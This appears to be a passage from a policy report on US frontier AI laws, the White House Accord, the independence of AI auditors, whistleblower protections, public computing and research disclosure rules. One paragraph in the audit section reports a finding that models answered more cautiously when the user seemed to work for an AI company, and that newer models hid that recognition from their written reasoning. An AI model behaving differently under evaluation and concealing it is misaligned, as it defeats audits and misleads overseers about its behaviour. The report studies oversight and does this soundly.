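| **Takes effect** | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, but safety frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| **Deadline for reporting a serious incident** | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
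| **Compulsory outside audit** | No | No | Every year |

The Californian law in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including those used in later refinement. Most of the duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. These companies must publish and follow a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and review it every year. When they release a new model, they must summarise their risk assessments and say how far outsiders took part. They must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally, which academics would otherwise be unlikely to hear about.

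New York originally planned a tougher law. An amendment adopted California's revenue threshold and cut the maximum fines by nine-tenths, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. New York kept a shorter deadline than California's for reporting incidents and gave a new office in its financial regulator the power to write further rules, as Pozza, Scott and White explain in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Illinois followed both states closely. Like California, it shortens the incident deadline to 24 hours if people are in imminent danger, according to Illinois Senate GOP's *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three laws together form a national standard because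 developers offer the same models in every state.

The fines are small for companies of this size. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, which Anthropic earned about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. Only the state's attorney general can sue, so the law gives an injured user no new claim. A company can be fined for hiding information, making misleading statements or breaking its own framework, but not simply for releasing a model that does harm. Since the company writes the framework, it has a reason to promise little. However, it must publish and justify any important change to an existing framework within 30 days, so it would have to weaken one in public.

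### Which concerns do these laws leave out?

California's law counts a risk as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property. The model must also have contributed by giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without real human supervision, or escaping its developer's or user's control. A medical chatbot that recommended a fatal dose to 60 patients would probably not qualify.

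This definition fits the concerns of researchers who worry most about catastrophe. It leaves out biased decisions, emotional dependence, and most of what the UCL survey's respondents named first, including misinformation and lost jobs. It would not cover GPT-4o's flattery or the deaths of individual teenagers.

Academics will also learn a limited amount from the incident reports, because California exempts them from its public records law and will publish only anonymised totals, starting in 2027. Companies may remove trade secrets and security details from the documents they publish, but must describe what kind of information they removed and why.

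There is plenty of evidence that companies have adopted these measures, but very little that the measures have had an effect. California's legislature noted in the law that the major developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily, so a framework on a company's website is weak evidence that the law changed anything. Stronger evidence would be a company that published its first framework in 2026 or later, or one that delayed a release because it would have broken the company's own framework.

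Two common objections to AI regulation, that it will burden small developers and delay useful products, are fairly weak against these laws. California's fines apply only to large developers, and a company may publish its risk summary on the day it releases the model. New York also exempts universities doing academic research, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*. But because these laws don't delay releases, they also do little about companies that release models too early.

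The thresholds could also let a well-funded laboratory with few customers train a dangerous model and avoid most of the duties. So could a company that learned to train capable models with less computing power. California's lawmakers anticipated some of this and required a state department to recommend any needed changes to the definitions every year.

Anthropic backed SB 53, while two industry groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, opposed it, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Anthropic may have supported the bill because it takes the risks seriously. It also had a commercial reason, since it already published a framework and the law would make its rivals publish one too.

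### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement that its signatories called "morally binding". Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes its four commitments. Each company will monitor its models for dangerous abilities, give an internal team the power to check that the monitoring works, bring in an independent auditor or evaluator, and have a committee of independent directors review the results.

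The Accord had no deadlines, but the companies agreed on some in December. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX promised to form their internal teams, hire auditors and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026. They are also to have minimum standards for those controls, and to aim to hold the board committee's first meeting, by 31 January 2027. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

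The Accord could bring in outside auditors a year before Illinois requires them, and it covers the whole country. But a company that misses a deadline risks only embarrassment and the government's displeasure. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up part of the deal as "police yourselves". Companies could give the promises legal force by writing them into the frameworks they publish in California, where the state can fine large developers for breaking their own rules. The Accord's list of dangers is close to California's and centres on cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, so it too does little for researchers who worry about misinformation or dependence.

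### Who pays the auditors?

AI companies hire their own auditors. The Illinois law requires a developer to retain an auditor that is independent and has technical expertise, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The Accord is looser, and Desai (2026) objects in *Schellman CEO* that it does not define who is qualified, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. An auditor could help design a company's controls and then be paid to approve them. Desai runs a firm that sells AI audits and would benefit from strict rules on who may do them, but anyone can check her point against the wording of the Accord.

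An auditor who wants to keep a client has a reason to be lenient. If an audit costs $3 million a year and the auditor hopes to keep the work for ten years, a harsh first report puts $27 million of future fees at risk. A firm with many clients and a reputation to protect might still report honestly, but only six companies signed the Accord, so each one matters a great deal to a specialist auditor.

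A field experiment in India suggests that changing how auditors are chosen and paid can help. In Gujarat, factories chose and paid the firms that measured their pollution, and these auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. In a study published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories they inspected then cut their pollution. A government could copy this arrangement by charging AI developers a fee to fund audits and choosing the auditors itself.

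AI would be harder to audit than factory smoke. The researchers in Gujarat could prove an auditor wrong by measuring the smoke again, but Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that there is no agreed standard for a rigorous AI audit. A model may also behave differently during an inspection. In August 2026 the nonprofit laboratory Transluce found that models gave somewhat more cautious answers when the user appeared to work for an AI company. The effect was small on average, but newer models no longer revealed in their written reasoning that they had recognised the user.

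Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, has proposed placing evaluators inside companies, with access similar to that of the company's own risk staff and a right to publish. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, agrees that auditors need to talk to staff, because a million documents can be as useless as none. But he told Krywko that auditors who are given a desk and invited to Friday drinks soon befriend the staff and find it hard to criticise them. Amodei's proposal would let Anthropic remove security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary material from the findings, but not material that is merely unfavourable. Lilian Edwards, an emerita law professor at Newcastle, expects decisions about what to remove to be "political and commercial".

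Qualified auditors are also scarce. An early version of SB 53 would have delayed mandatory audits until 2030 to give the profession time to grow, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* notes that the final law dropped the audit requirement. Illinois will require audits from 2028, two years earlier than the California draft. If there are still too few good auditors then, companies may pay a lot for superficial reports. Desai warns that costly audits could shut out smaller firms if the practice spreads to them.

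Even a good audit has a narrow scope. In Illinois, the auditor checks whether a company obeys the law and has adequate internal controls for doing so. Under the Accord, the auditor checks whether the company's controls work as intended. A company could pass both audits and still release a model that many academics consider too dangerous, as long as it followed its own procedures.

### Protecting people who report a danger

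California's law forbids frontier developers to punish or silence employees who report a danger, if their job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the law's transparency rules. They can report to the attorney general, a federal authority, or a manager or colleague with the power to investigate. These protections do not cover reports to journalists or academics.

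The law makes retaliation fairly risky for the company. An employee who sues over a dismissal, for example, must show that the report probably contributed to it. The company must then meet a stricter standard, "clear and convincing" evidence, to prove that it would have dismissed the person anyway. A court can order the company to pay the employee's legal fees and can stop the retaliation before the case ends. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, give the person who made the report monthly updates, and share the reports with their directors each quarter. Illinois has created its own confidential channels and protections, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

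Many of the employees who have complained about AI companies would get little from these rules. OpenAI's economists were reportedly unhappy about research on jobs, which is unrelated to weapons or escaped models. Signatories of the 2024 "right to warn" letter wanted both current and former employees to be free to speak to the public, but California's definition does not mention former staff or contractors. An engineer outside the safety team has to rely on the state's general whistleblower law, which covers reports of illegal conduct but not of dangers that are legal.

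Past disclosures from technology companies also tended to concern ordinary harms. Documents that Frances Haugen took from Facebook described its research on Instagram and teenagers' mental health. Later, four Meta employees gave Congress documents to support their allegation that the company had hidden evidence of risks to children using its virtual-reality products. Bak-Coleman and colleagues recount that the four also said Meta's lawyers had advised researchers not to collect some sensitive data. Meta replied that any deletions would have been to protect children's privacy. Neither set of documents described harms that would have met California's definition of catastrophic risk, but outsiders learned from both about research they could not have done themselves.

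Nobody has published figures on how often AI employees use the new protections. California's attorney general has to produce anonymised annual reports from January 2027, but these will be hard to interpret because a low number could mean that companies are behaving well, that few employees qualify or that staff are still afraid.

Anthropic's stock-market listing may give its employees another way to report misconduct. Federal law protects staff of listed companies who report suspected fraud against shareholders, and the Securities and Exchange Commission pays informants 10% to 30% of the money it collects in large cases. Someone who knew a company had lied to investors about its safety tests could report it this way, even if the danger was not catastrophic.

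The main objection to wider whistleblower protection is that employees would sometimes reveal trade secrets, or instructions for misusing a model, over a danger that turned out not to exist. That is a good reason to send technical details to a regulator first, but a weaker reason to deny protection to reports about job losses or children's safety, because a regulator could keep those confidential too.

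### Public money and computing power

The National AI Research Resource is the main American plan for giving academics computing power and data so that they don't have to ask companies for them. A 2023 proposal would have given it $2.6 billion over six years, which the Brookings article called modest compared with industry's spending. That is about $433 million a year. Meta alone planned to spend up to $65 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025, or up to 150 times as much.

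Academics can test a chatbot like ChatGPT without building a rival to it, so the comparison understates what the plan could achieve. Shared among 1,000 research groups, $433 million a year would give each group $433,000. That is more than the highest cost estimate for the language-processing project that the AI100 panel thought most academics could not afford. The money would pay for many audits and studies of smaller models, though the groups would still lack the records of commercial chatbots.

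The US government has set up a smaller version, a pilot that the National Science Foundation began in January 2024. Companies including Nvidia and Microsoft donated some of the computing power and credits, so researchers who used those donations gained equipment but still depended on companies. Britain has gone further towards public ownership with Isambard-AI, a £225 million supercomputer in Bristol that opened fully in 2025. It has about 5,400 advanced chips, compared with 100,000 in the cluster that Elon Musk's xAI opened the year before.

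New York has a university consortium, Empire AI, and California wants a public computing cluster called CalCompute. California's SB 53 calls for a 14-member planning group, including academics, union representatives and consumer advocates, to report by January 2027 on the cluster's cost and who should be allowed to use it. But that part of the law takes effect only if the legislature funds it.

Universities also need to keep the researchers who could use the chips. The Brookings article suggests copying the Canada Research Chairs, which help universities pay competitive salaries to selected researchers. The top 1% of company researchers earn about $1.55 million a year more than their university counterparts, so closing that gap for 100 professors would cost about $155 million a year, over a third of the annual budget in the 2023 plan. Paying for more doctoral students would be cheaper, but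 about two-thirds of new AI PhDs in North America go to companies, so part of the subsidy would train future company employees.

Governments that fund research also have interests. In 2025, the National Science Foundation stopped supporting some research on misinformation, a decision that had nothing to do with companies. A researcher with two or three kinds of funder is safer than one who depends entirely on either a government or a company. So far, the evidence for public computing is mostly about adoption, such as the number of chips installed and projects approved. Evidence of its effect would be a study of harm that academics completed on public machines after a company had declined to support it.

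### Disclosure rules at journals and conferences

Public money will not remove company ties, so readers also need to know about them. Leading journals require authors to declare recent competing interests, and in 2020 NeurIPS began asking authors to declare their funding and competing interests. Compliance is poor, at least in social media research. About half the papers in one collection had a disclosable tie, but only a fifth mentioned any.

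Bak-Coleman and colleagues found another sign of missing declarations. Meta's research blog names more than 1,000 people who received its open grants or fellowships, but a database search found only 472 papers by independent academics that acknowledged Meta's funding. The first figure counts people and the second counts papers, so they aren't directly comparable; some students with fellowships may never have published, and some grant holders may have published many times. Stronger evidence comes from papers in which authors thanked a company for money and then declared no competing interests. People who wanted to hide the tie would hardly have mentioned it, so many authors probably do not understand the rules.

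Some of the proposed remedies would be easy to adopt. Journals could ask about ties to companies several times during submission and specify that past grants, joint papers and special access to data all count. They could also check old papers for missing declarations and share a database of researchers' ties, so that authors would not have to remember every grant. Editors and reviewers would declare their ties as well. Bak-Coleman and colleagues also suggest compulsory retraction when authors fail to disclose. That seems too harsh for an honest mistake, because it would remove sound results from the literature along with biased ones. A prominent correction would be enough to inform readers of the undisclosed tie.

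Declaring a conflict of interest can also make bias worse. In a 2005 experiment by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, people guessed the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who had seen it up close. Some advisers earned more if the guesses were too high. When they had to disclose this incentive, they exaggerated more, and the people they advised did not correct for it enough. The result may not fully apply to scientific papers, which reviewers and critics can examine in detail, but it is a reason not to treat disclosure as a cure for bias.

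Requiring researchers to register studies before they begin would probably do more. In drug research, sponsors' products had a smaller advantage in trials registered in advance, which is some of the better evidence that any measure here works. Journals that publish research on technology do not usually require registration, and Bak-Coleman and colleagues note that they often accept companies' experiments on people without approval from an independent ethics board. If journals required both, outsiders could count the studies that companies started but never published.

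Even with registration, a company could change its platform during a study. During the 2020 election study, Meta introduced 63 temporary measures against harmful content that were not in the registered plans. A company could also look at its own data first and register only the studies it expects to go well. The rules would also burden independent researchers more than companies, because academics often have to work with existing data and may not be allowed to share them. Journals could accept a clear account of those limits in place of a registered plan.
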